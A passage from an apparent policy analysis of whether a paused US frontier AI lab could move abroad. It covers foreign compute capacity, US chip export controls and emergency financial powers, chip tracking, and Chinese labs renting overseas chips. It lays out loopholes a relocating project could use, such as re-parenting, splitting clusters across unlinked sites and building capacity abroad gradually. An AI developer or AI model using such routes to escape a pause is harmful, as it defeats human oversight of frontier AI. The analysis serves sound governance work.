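| Prometheus | United States | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
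| New Carlisle | United States | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 560,000 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 | Not named | Not named |
| Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | Oracle | Not named |
| Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | Nscale | Microsoft |

The data center company DayOne operates Nusajaya, which is about as big as New Carlisle was a year earlier, when New Carlisle was the world's largest AI site at 300,000 H100e. But the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all the major AI data centers on public record in Europe together appeared to contain less computing power than New Carlisle alone. It found no major concentration of AI chips in operation in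 Australia, Italy or South Korea. The largest site planned in the Gulf, in the United Arab Emirates, had no chips running in June.

On size alone, all three foreign sites in the table could train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, though Sines could only just do so. A team that wants to match today's models would need 83,000 H100s for its whole research program, by the high estimate. Batam has about that many, and Nusajaya has enough for three such programs. If Anthropic's next large pretraining run needs 430,000 H100s, as Nesov's guess implies, none of the three sites could have held it. That may have changed, since Epoch AI projected that Nusajaya would reach 490,000 H100e in October.

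Even if a site is large enough, the project would have to persuade Oracle to rent out Batam, or Nscale and Microsoft to give up Sines, and Oracle and Microsoft are American hyperscalers. Epoch AI lists an American owner or user for both of those sites, but lists no owner or user at all for Nusajaya. Several customers may also share a site, each with a separate group of machines. A building with 280,000 H100e would then contain several smaller clusters, and joining them would require installing new network equipment and removing the current users.

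The three foreign sites together have about 396,000 H100e, only 11 percent of the 3.6 million that were outside the United States and China six months earlier. Some of the rest is surely in large sites that Epoch AI had not yet surveyed in June. Much of it is probably in smaller sites, including ordinary commercial data centers where a company rents a few rooms. A relocated team could use the smaller sites for its experiments but not for its final training run.

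### How much is spare

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e, or 20 to 30 percent of the world total. Google and Meta owned about a third, but perhaps only half of that went to their frontier AI laboratories, because much of it ran advertising and recommendation systems or served Google's cloud customers. The hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add up to 5 percent. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work, especially for Google and Meta.

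At least 6 million H100e were already in use for work other than frontier AI, such as choosing which posts people see, running open-weight models, generating video, or training smaller companies' models, so less than half of the world's AI chips are available. The leading developers' known sites are nearly all in the United States, so most of the compute abroad is probably used for this other work. Rental prices also suggest that few chips are idle. The hourly price of a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and owners with idle chips would have struggled to charge more.

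A relocated project could still get the compute, because owners can switch a site from one customer to another. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A foreign owner might make a similar deal with a relocated project that had enough money. To match today's models, the project would have to take over at most 3 or 4 percent of the compute running outside the United States and China.

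Without a pause, that would get harder each year. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world total and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Other customers would be competing for the rest.

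A pause could reverse the trend and free chips in countries where it does not apply. Half of OpenAI's compute went to research, which came to some 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the pause stopped that research, the owners of the machines would look for other customers. Companies that now rent in Malaysia or Portugal might then move their work to cheaper chips in America, leaving the machines they had rented free for a relocated project. If work moved from abroad filled only a tenth of the 870,000, 87,000 H100e would become available abroad, slightly more than the high estimate of what is needed to match today's models. Much of the halted capacity might instead go to serving the paused companies' own users, whose demand has been growing fast. But an assessor who counts only the chips that are free before a pause could underestimate how many a relocated team would find afterwards.

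## Checking what the United States could block: chips, money and company moves

Most AI chips a relocated team might use abroad are American designs, and the United States claims authority over them long after they leave the factory. A president could use that authority to keep new chips from a relocated project, and other laws to freeze its money. But the rules in force in December 2026 are about China and hardly affect an American company that takes its own work abroad.

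### How chip controls reach other countries

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends goods out of the United States, a reexport sends them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives them a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. A Malaysian company that resells American chips to another Malaysian company may therefore need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the EAR.

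Controls only on goods leaving the United States would miss most AI chips, which have never been in the country. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but its main manufacturer, TSMC, makes them in Taiwan, and many go directly from there to buyers elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips by applying the EAR to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every factory that makes advanced chips depends on at least one of these. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added new versions of the rule. In January 2025 BIS extended the version for advanced chips to more destinations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That version now applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*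 (2026).

A chip that is subject to the EAR needs a license only for some destinations, users and uses. BIS sorts countries into groups according to the concern they raise. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Group D:4 covers missile technology concerns and has long included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies. Controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's newest rule restores the earlier license requirements for groups D:1 (national security), D:4 and D:5.

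Deliveries of AI chips to the Gulf therefore need a license, even when the buyer is American. If a relocated project settled there and needed new chips, the Commerce Department could refuse to license them.

A company's nationality can also matter more than its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland.

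The United States cannot directly enforce its rules in Taiwan, so its control over chips made there depends on the manufacturers' compliance. They have good reason to comply because they need American tools and software. There are also few of them to monitor. Belfield found that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. BIS also presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless its designer or packager has approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The newest rule leaves fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled when its designer is in a country where AI chips need a license. A company that relocated to Abu Dhabi would therefore have trouble getting TSMC to make chips it had designed.

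### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, companies that could not buy American chips could still rent them. BIS concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies used this opening to rent chips in other countries.

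BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, restricts some rentals of computing power by controlling the chips' end use, though it does not classify rental as an export. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. If the data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the license. Centers already serving such customers had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

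"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of chip speed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer GB200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports a consistent White House estimate from 2025 that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

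A cluster of 760 H100s is very small for frontier training. Running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the upper estimate for most of this year's Claude models. A project trying to match today's models would use 35,000 to 83,000 H100s for a year, which is 46 to 109 times the 760-H100 threshold. If BIS applied that threshold to relocated American projects, it would cover any serious one today. In two years it might not, because algorithmic progress could reduce the number of H100s needed for a training run from 29,000 to about 800, barely above the threshold.

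A customer cannot avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten connected buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. BIS counts unconnected sites separately, so a team could in theory spread 35,000 H100s over 47 of them and stay below the limit at each. That setup would be enough for many of its experiments but not for its final run.

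The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Two of the largest known sites outside the United States and China, Nusajaya and Batam, are in these countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the license, as long as someone files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

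For a company that wants new chips, the license requirements now look like this:

| Where the chips would go | US company | Same company with a new British parent | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, most of Europe | No license | No license | License |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, but reports | License | License |
| Gulf states | License | License | License |

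Suppose a paused American lab leases 50,000 H100s in Malaysia. The end-use control does not apply, because the lab is not Chinese, and the exclusion for American companies lets it bring in new chips without a license. Only the pause could forbid the lease. If the lab re-registers under a British parent, it loses the exclusion and needs a license to bring new chips into Malaysia. But it could still rent chips already running there and freely import new ones into Britain.

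This gap exists because the rule was designed to keep advanced chips from China, not to deal with American labs that move abroad. Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule because America's best chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy".

A government could write a new rule quickly. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued this one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first inviting public comment. Deciding whom to cover would be harder. A supplier can look up whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, but a relocated project may be a month-old company in Abu Dhabi with local shareholders. BIS could put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties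 that suppliers need a license to deal with, but the founders could set up another. A better test might be what the customer does, such as whether it trains models with more than a certain number of FLOP. Data centers would then have to ask customers about their work as well as their ownership.

The new rule also shows how the government might reach chips that are already abroad. It treats a change of customer as a change of use, which brings chips already delivered under the license requirement. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements with Chinese customers "contestable", so companies may fight them in court. If a foreign owner ignores the rule, the main penalty is losing access to future chips. An operator like Nusajaya's, which is still expanding, could hardly risk that, though an owner who is content with existing machines for the next two years has less to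 lose.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. That rule would have required a license for advanced chips everywhere, but treated three groups of countries differently. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have imported chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo could have imported almost none. The rest, which included Portugal, Malaysia and the Gulf states, would have had quotas. A trusted company based in one of these countries could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. Trusted companies from partner countries could have placed no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group.

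The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. If it had enforced the rule, the quotas would have slowed the growth of foreign computing power that a relocated project could later use, but they would have done little to limit it in Britain or Japan.

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally have refused one unless the recipient was in a partner country. Without that control, the EAR no longer has a category for model weights. Theft law may apply to a team that takes its employer's leading closed model abroad, but not to a company that sends its own model to a foreign affiliate.

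Restoring the old control would not cover most of this year's Claude models, because they were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping today's models in the United States during a pause would require a lower threshold, or one based on what a model can do.

### Whether a company could leave at all

Anders Woodruff, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a frontier company could not leave even if it badly wanted to. The argument has five premises:

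1. To escape American control, a company must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country.
2. The president can stop the chips with export controls and the money with emergency powers, without a vote in Congress.
3. A company could not move so much in secret.
4. If it abandoned its American assets, it would fall too far behind to compete.
5. The government would want to stop it, even if it were moving to an allied country.

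The claim about chip exports is the most secure. A company that ships servers to its own building abroad is exporting them, even without a sale, so the government can require a license. It doesn't currently require one for countries such as Britain, but it could impose that requirement in weeks.

Whether the company could manage without its American chips depends on its aims. Woodruff assumes it could not, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, but acknowledges finding no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is. The assumption holds for a company that wants to lead, which would need about half of the computing power outside the United States and China. A team that only wants to match today's models would need 1 or 2 percent of it.

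Woodruff also says the government could threaten chip manufacturers with the loss of American equipment and software if they supplied the company with new chips. That would hurt a lab that must expand every year, but a project that needs one year on rented machines could finish before it had to replace any of them.

Chips are also harder to move secretly than researchers or weights. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff, and someone would certainly notice. A few hundred researchers who resign over several months and join a foreign lab have no hardware to hide, and they don't need secrecy if their departure is legal. Weights are easy to move too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Woodruff expects that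 the government would become suspicious if a very capable model appeared without long training runs, but the model would already be abroad by then.

Woodruff concedes that these measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. The argument therefore applies to companies and largely does not cover three hundred researchers with a foreign sponsor.

### Emergency powers and banks

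To show that the United States could block money, Woodruff relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he or she can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Banks and companies under US jurisdiction must comply, and people who deliberately break the order can go to prison. A departing company can hardly avoid the act, because it needs to deal with foreign landlords, investors or governments.

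An American company moving abroad is an unusual foreign threat, but a government in the middle of a pause could make a fairly good case that it is one. The government would already have decided that frontier development is dangerous, and that development would now be happening abroad. Courts have usually accepted presidents' judgments about emergencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, but Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, while an order against a departing company would be an outright restriction. This reply is convincing because the act's main purpose is to block transactions.

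The legal case for blocking transfers of model weights is weaker, because Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from the act, whatever their format and whether or not anyone pays for them. The law's examples include publications, films, compact disks and artworks. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the government from restricting the video app TikTok. Woodruff lists model weights among the things an order could block but does not discuss the exemption.

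Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption covers weights. Weights are files of numbers, and a company that publishes them looks like a publisher. The government would reply that closed weights work more like a machine than a book. It could also point out that the exemption excludes some exports already controlled on other grounds, including national security, though that argument was stronger while the EAR had a category for weights. Treasury has also long interpreted the exemption as covering only material that already exists, so a contract to train a new model abroad would get no protection. The exemption would therefore protect a finished model far better than a new research program, and it would not protect chips, leases or salaries.

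Without American banks, a relocated company would struggle to operate. It would also lose American investors and nearly every large international bank, because any foreign bank with business in the United States would have to refuse it. This might well put a company like Anthropic out of business, since it spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

For a smaller project, renting enough chips for a year to match today's models would cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion, at $2 per chip-hour. A rich host government could pay that through a domestic bank in its own currency, or provide time on state-owned machines instead. Financial sanctions would keep the project from using Oracle, Microsoft and probably Nscale. They would work less well against a state that sponsored the project, unless the United States threatened the state itself.

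### Slow departures, allies and a divided government

Woodruff argues that moving staff and data centers gradually would also provoke a strong reaction. This argument is less convincing than the case against a sudden move. Woodruff cites as evidence a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States, but notes that the rule is gone. American companies can now expand in Malaysia or Portugal for ordinary commercial reasons, and the exclusion in the November rule makes this easier in five countries.

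A company that expected a pause could build up computing capacity abroad for years without breaking any law or causing alarm. Only the last step, handing control of it to a foreign company, would look like leaving. The government could still freeze the transfer under IEEPA, but it would have much less time, and the chips would already be out of the country. To guard against this, policymakers would have to limit foreign expansion before the pause took effect.

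For cases where the host country is an ally, Woodruff cites three precedents: American pressure on foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, on allies to restrict chip sales to China, and on European companies to respect sanctions on Iran. All three show that the United States can penalize allies for refusing. The comparisons are imperfect, because European governments did not stand to gain a world-class industry from trade with Iran. A country that takes in a frontier lab might gain one, so it would withstand more pressure before giving the lab up.

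The United States could still threaten a country that hosted a relocated lab with many measures like those BIS lists for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. These include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a worse standing in the export control system. Some allies could respond with threats of their own, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Such a dispute would probably end in negotiation, and the lab might keep working in the meantime.

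Everything so far assumes the government wants to stop the move. Woodruff thinks it would want to, because the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025 and both parties worry about losing the American lead. The departure of a well-known lab would also dominate the news for weeks.

Chip policy toward China shows how quickly such views can change. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy for some chips bound for China (Federal Register, 2026), and the government still reviews sales of Nvidia's H200 there case by case. In November the administration tightened the rules on remote access, and BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. An agency rarely says that others wrote its rules, so the statement suggests some disagreement inside the government.

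Some members of Congress want stricter chip controls. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including them in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

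Woodruff answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that chip sales to China earn money for American companies and a later government can stop them, while a lab that leaves takes its profits with it and may never return. This is a good reason to expect more resistance to a departure than to chip sales.

Who imposed the pause matters more. The president mostly decides how to use export controls and emergency powers. If Congress passed a pause over a veto, or a court ordered one, a president who opposed it might be slow to pursue companies that left. A president who wanted American dominance might even prefer to let them go to a friendly country, where they could keep working with the United States. Lawmakers who want a pause to hold should require the controls by statute, with deadlines, rather than leave them to the president. The Sanders–Casar bill at least includes export controls.

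### Finding chips that have moved

Enforcing any order about chips depends on the government's ability to find them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that BIS has very few people to do this. The Chip Security Act, another bill that Congress may add to the defense bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show where they are.

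Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to check on AI chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation by the chip itself. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four requirements.

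In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down the area. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to answer from another place.

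The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still says pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections. Nvidia representatives have privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the measures "potentially infeasible".

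Even if Congress passes the bill this month, tracking would take time to start. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the mechanisms. That version also lets the department choose periodic inspections over pings. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that an owner who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand. A faster start may be possible, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that the government could introduce within about a year. The requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it would miss many of those already abroad.

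During a pause, location verification would help most against a company that secretly shipped its servers abroad, which is already the hardest kind of move to hide. It would help very little against a company renting computing capacity there. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. To find a relocated team, the government would need the data center's customer records, and a foreign operator has little reason to share them unless it has American owners or wants more American chips.

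## Judging whether foreign cloud capacity could be rented

OpenAI and Anthropic built their leading models mostly on other companies' machines. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Their researchers are used to running jobs in other companies' data centers, so using a cluster in Malaysia or Japan would not change their daily work much. The team could move by signing a new rental contract and would not need to ship any chips.

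### What a tenant needs

A tenant needs enough chips on one fast network for long enough. Cloud companies often rent out blocks of a few hundred chips, which are enough for experiments but not for a large final run. But some contracts are much bigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e each, these chips come to about 36,000 H100e, just above the low estimate for a year-long program to match today's models. So a foreign company has already rented roughly what such a project would need, in a country with close ties to Washington.

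The length of the lease may be harder to agree on. Cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips, so they want tenants who will stay until the loans are repaid. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A relocated team might want only one year, and it would have no revenue or credit history. An operator would probably ask for most of the money in advance or for a guarantee from the host government.

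If the operator has to install new machines, the delay after delivery can be short. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave took about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

The operator must also be willing to take the risk, and its bank must accept the payments. Both depend on how much the operator fears the pausing government.

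### What the chips would cost

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, gives an upper limit on price. Dividing $15 billion by the roughly 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1 alone gives $50,000 per H100e a year, or $5.70 an hour. The true price must be lower, because the lease also includes part of Colossus 2. At $50,000, the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost about $1.5 billion for a year, or $400 million for the 100 days of the final run.

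Anthropic may have paid a large premium, as Epoch AI points out, since it needed a great deal of computing power quickly. Open-market prices are lower but have risen steeply. An index from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity, put one hour on an Nvidia B300 at $4.55 in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, a rise of 70 percent. By November 24 the price had slipped to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A B300 is about as fast as a GB200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so it counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. The table converts these prices and applies them to the two smaller aims:

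| Price used | Per H100e-hour | Match today's models, one year | Keep improving on them, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, November 2025 | $1.80 | $0.6–1.3 billion | $1.6–3.2 billion |
| B300, late November 2026 | $2.90 | $0.9–2.1 billion | $2.5–5 billion |
| Colossus lease, upper limit | $5.70 | $1.8–4.2 billion | $5–10 billion |

Only a rich government or a very large investor could pay the sums in the last column. Many more sponsors could afford to match today's models, though even that would make the project a major customer. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, valued the market for computing-center services in the main parts of Southeast Asia at $8.7 billion in 2025 and expected it to pass $10 billion in 2026. At current prices, the project would spend the equivalent of a tenth to a fifth of that.

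The shortage also limits what a tenant can rent, whatever the price. A pause would ease the shortage, since Epoch AI attributes much of the tight supply in early 2026 to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Chinese labs as a test case

For years, Chinese AI companies have trained competitive models on foreign chips they did not own, in countries under American pressure. A relocated team would have to do the same.

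Companies began renting access to restricted chips soon after the first chip controls. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek used third parties to rent access to Nvidia's A100, the leading chip before the H100.

Using rented servers abroad was sometimes clumsy at first. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for about 300 servers that their employer had rented in Malaysia. Colleagues at home had started preparing for the trip eight weeks earlier. Companies later stopped carrying drives and worked over the network instead, using servers in northern Europe as well as Southeast Asia.

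Larger companies followed, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which were training their newest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. Training had shifted offshore steadily since Washington moved to tighten controls in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TechSpot. In *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, data center staff said that many companies had settled on training abroad and serving users at home. Contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts by August 2026.

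Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and machines reserved for American frontier labs. That left about 9 million H100e that anyone could in principle have rented. The lower limit is 670,000 H100e, the total of the contracts that journalists had reported, and King thinks the true figure is close to it. A simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave about 1 million. Huxiu cites an estimate of about 1 million, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia.

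The size of the region's rental market supports the order of magnitude of this estimate. At the November 2025 price for B300s, 750,000 H100e would rent for about $12 billion a year, compared with CAICT's market figure of $8.7 billion. Older contracts were probably cheaper, and companies did not have all the chips for the whole year, which would help explain the gap. Even the low estimate of 670,000 H100e is at least eight times what a relocated team would need to match today's models.

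Moonshot, a Beijing startup, shows what such capacity can produce. Its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, came close to the best closed American models in several tests, Caijing reports. In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained its models on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. He also accused it of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's best model. These are accusations from a rival government, and if both are true, no one outside the company can tell how much of K3's quality came from the chips and how much from copying. Still, rented foreign machines were apparently enough for a small company to stay close behind the frontier. But after K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute, according to Huxiu.

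Renting worked for so long partly because it was legal. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told the news agency AFP that chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Caijing lists what could already bring penalties: renting while on a US blacklist, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and smuggling the chips into China. The Chinese experience is therefore good evidence that foreign operators will rent to almost anyone who pays, but much weaker evidence of what they do when the US government objects.

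### What changed in November 2026

The US government began to object seriously with its November 19 rule, which requires a license to serve Chinese companies above a low threshold. Some Chinese companies had expected the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that days earlier, three unnamed people told Reuters that companies were asking operators abroad to reserve capacity.

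The market reacted to the rule within weeks. According to Huxiu, Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia, and lenders froze loans to some projects in the region. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* says Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

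Moonshot normally has about six months between major releases and thinks the gap could grow to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, so the chip rule explains only some of its delay.

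Losing rented chips would be worse for a relocated team than for Moonshot, which would still have machines in China and could keep working at perhaps half its former pace. A team that owns no chips would have to stop work until it found another provider.

It is too early to know whether the rule will hold. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist who studies Asia, expects it to have a wide effect. She notes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center and that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to adapt by training at home and serving users from abroad, the reverse of what they did before. CSIS, in its older analysis, questioned whether the United States can enforce its chip controls in the long run, because several Chinese AI companies had got around earlier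 ones through intermediaries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot has reportedly also asked about data centers in Europe, mainly for serving users but also for training. The rule applies there too, but an operator in a country that needs no license for its chips has less contact with American officials.

The fall in rental prices is limited evidence that the rule freed up foreign cloud capacity. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, says that Asian cloud companies have spare capacity because of the rule and are trying to resell it to American customers. But he also says that prices started to fall in October, before the rule. His company also earns money from trading such capacity. The first strong test of the rule's effect will come after February 17, 2027, when operators that already served Chinese customers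 must have a license.

Meanwhile, the rule pushes Chinese tenants out of Southeast Asia and leaves operators there looking for customers without Chinese owners. If the operators lose most of their Chinese business, which totals roughly 750,000 H100e, a relocated American team would need only 5 to 11 percent of that capacity to match today's models. Unless Washington extends the rule to relocated projects, a side effect will be that they can rent capacity more easily.

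### Which operators would accept the project

How an operator answers will depend mostly on what the pausing government can do to it:

| Operator | What the US government can do | What the operator could lose | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data center of a US hyperscaler | Give orders to the parent company | Its entire American business | No |
| Independent foreign cloud with US chips | Cut off new chips and dollar payments | Growth, and the loans that depend on it | Depends on its expansion plans |
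| State-owned cloud | Put pressure on the state | The host's chip supply and its relations with Washington | Yes, if the host wants the project enough |

American hyperscalers are spending more than $21 billion on AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Much of the region's best new capacity will therefore belong to companies that Congress can regulate. An assessor estimating how much foreign capacity a halted project could rent should subtract this share first.

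Independent cloud companies are the most likely to rent capacity to a relocated lab, but their decisions are the hardest to predict. Some would see the lab as a replacement for lost Chinese business. But many have no other large business to support them during a dispute. Companies build only 16 percent of Southeast Asia's data centers for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States, according to The Business Times. The operators of the rest depend on rent from tenants to repay their loans. The same newspaper reports that banks now ask operators who uses their chips and want proof that the operators comply with the American rules. A bank worried about compliance could end a lease without any order from the US government.

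An independent operator might still accept if the sponsor paid in full in advance, because the operator could then repay its lenders. The Colossus prices suggest how large a premium a desperate tenant might offer.

A state-owned cloud has no commercial lender to satisfy, and its owner can decide that hosting a frontier lab is worth a dispute with the United States. But the same government may also want hundreds of thousands of American chips for other purposes, and a single lab would have to be very valuable to justify losing them.

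### Customer checks

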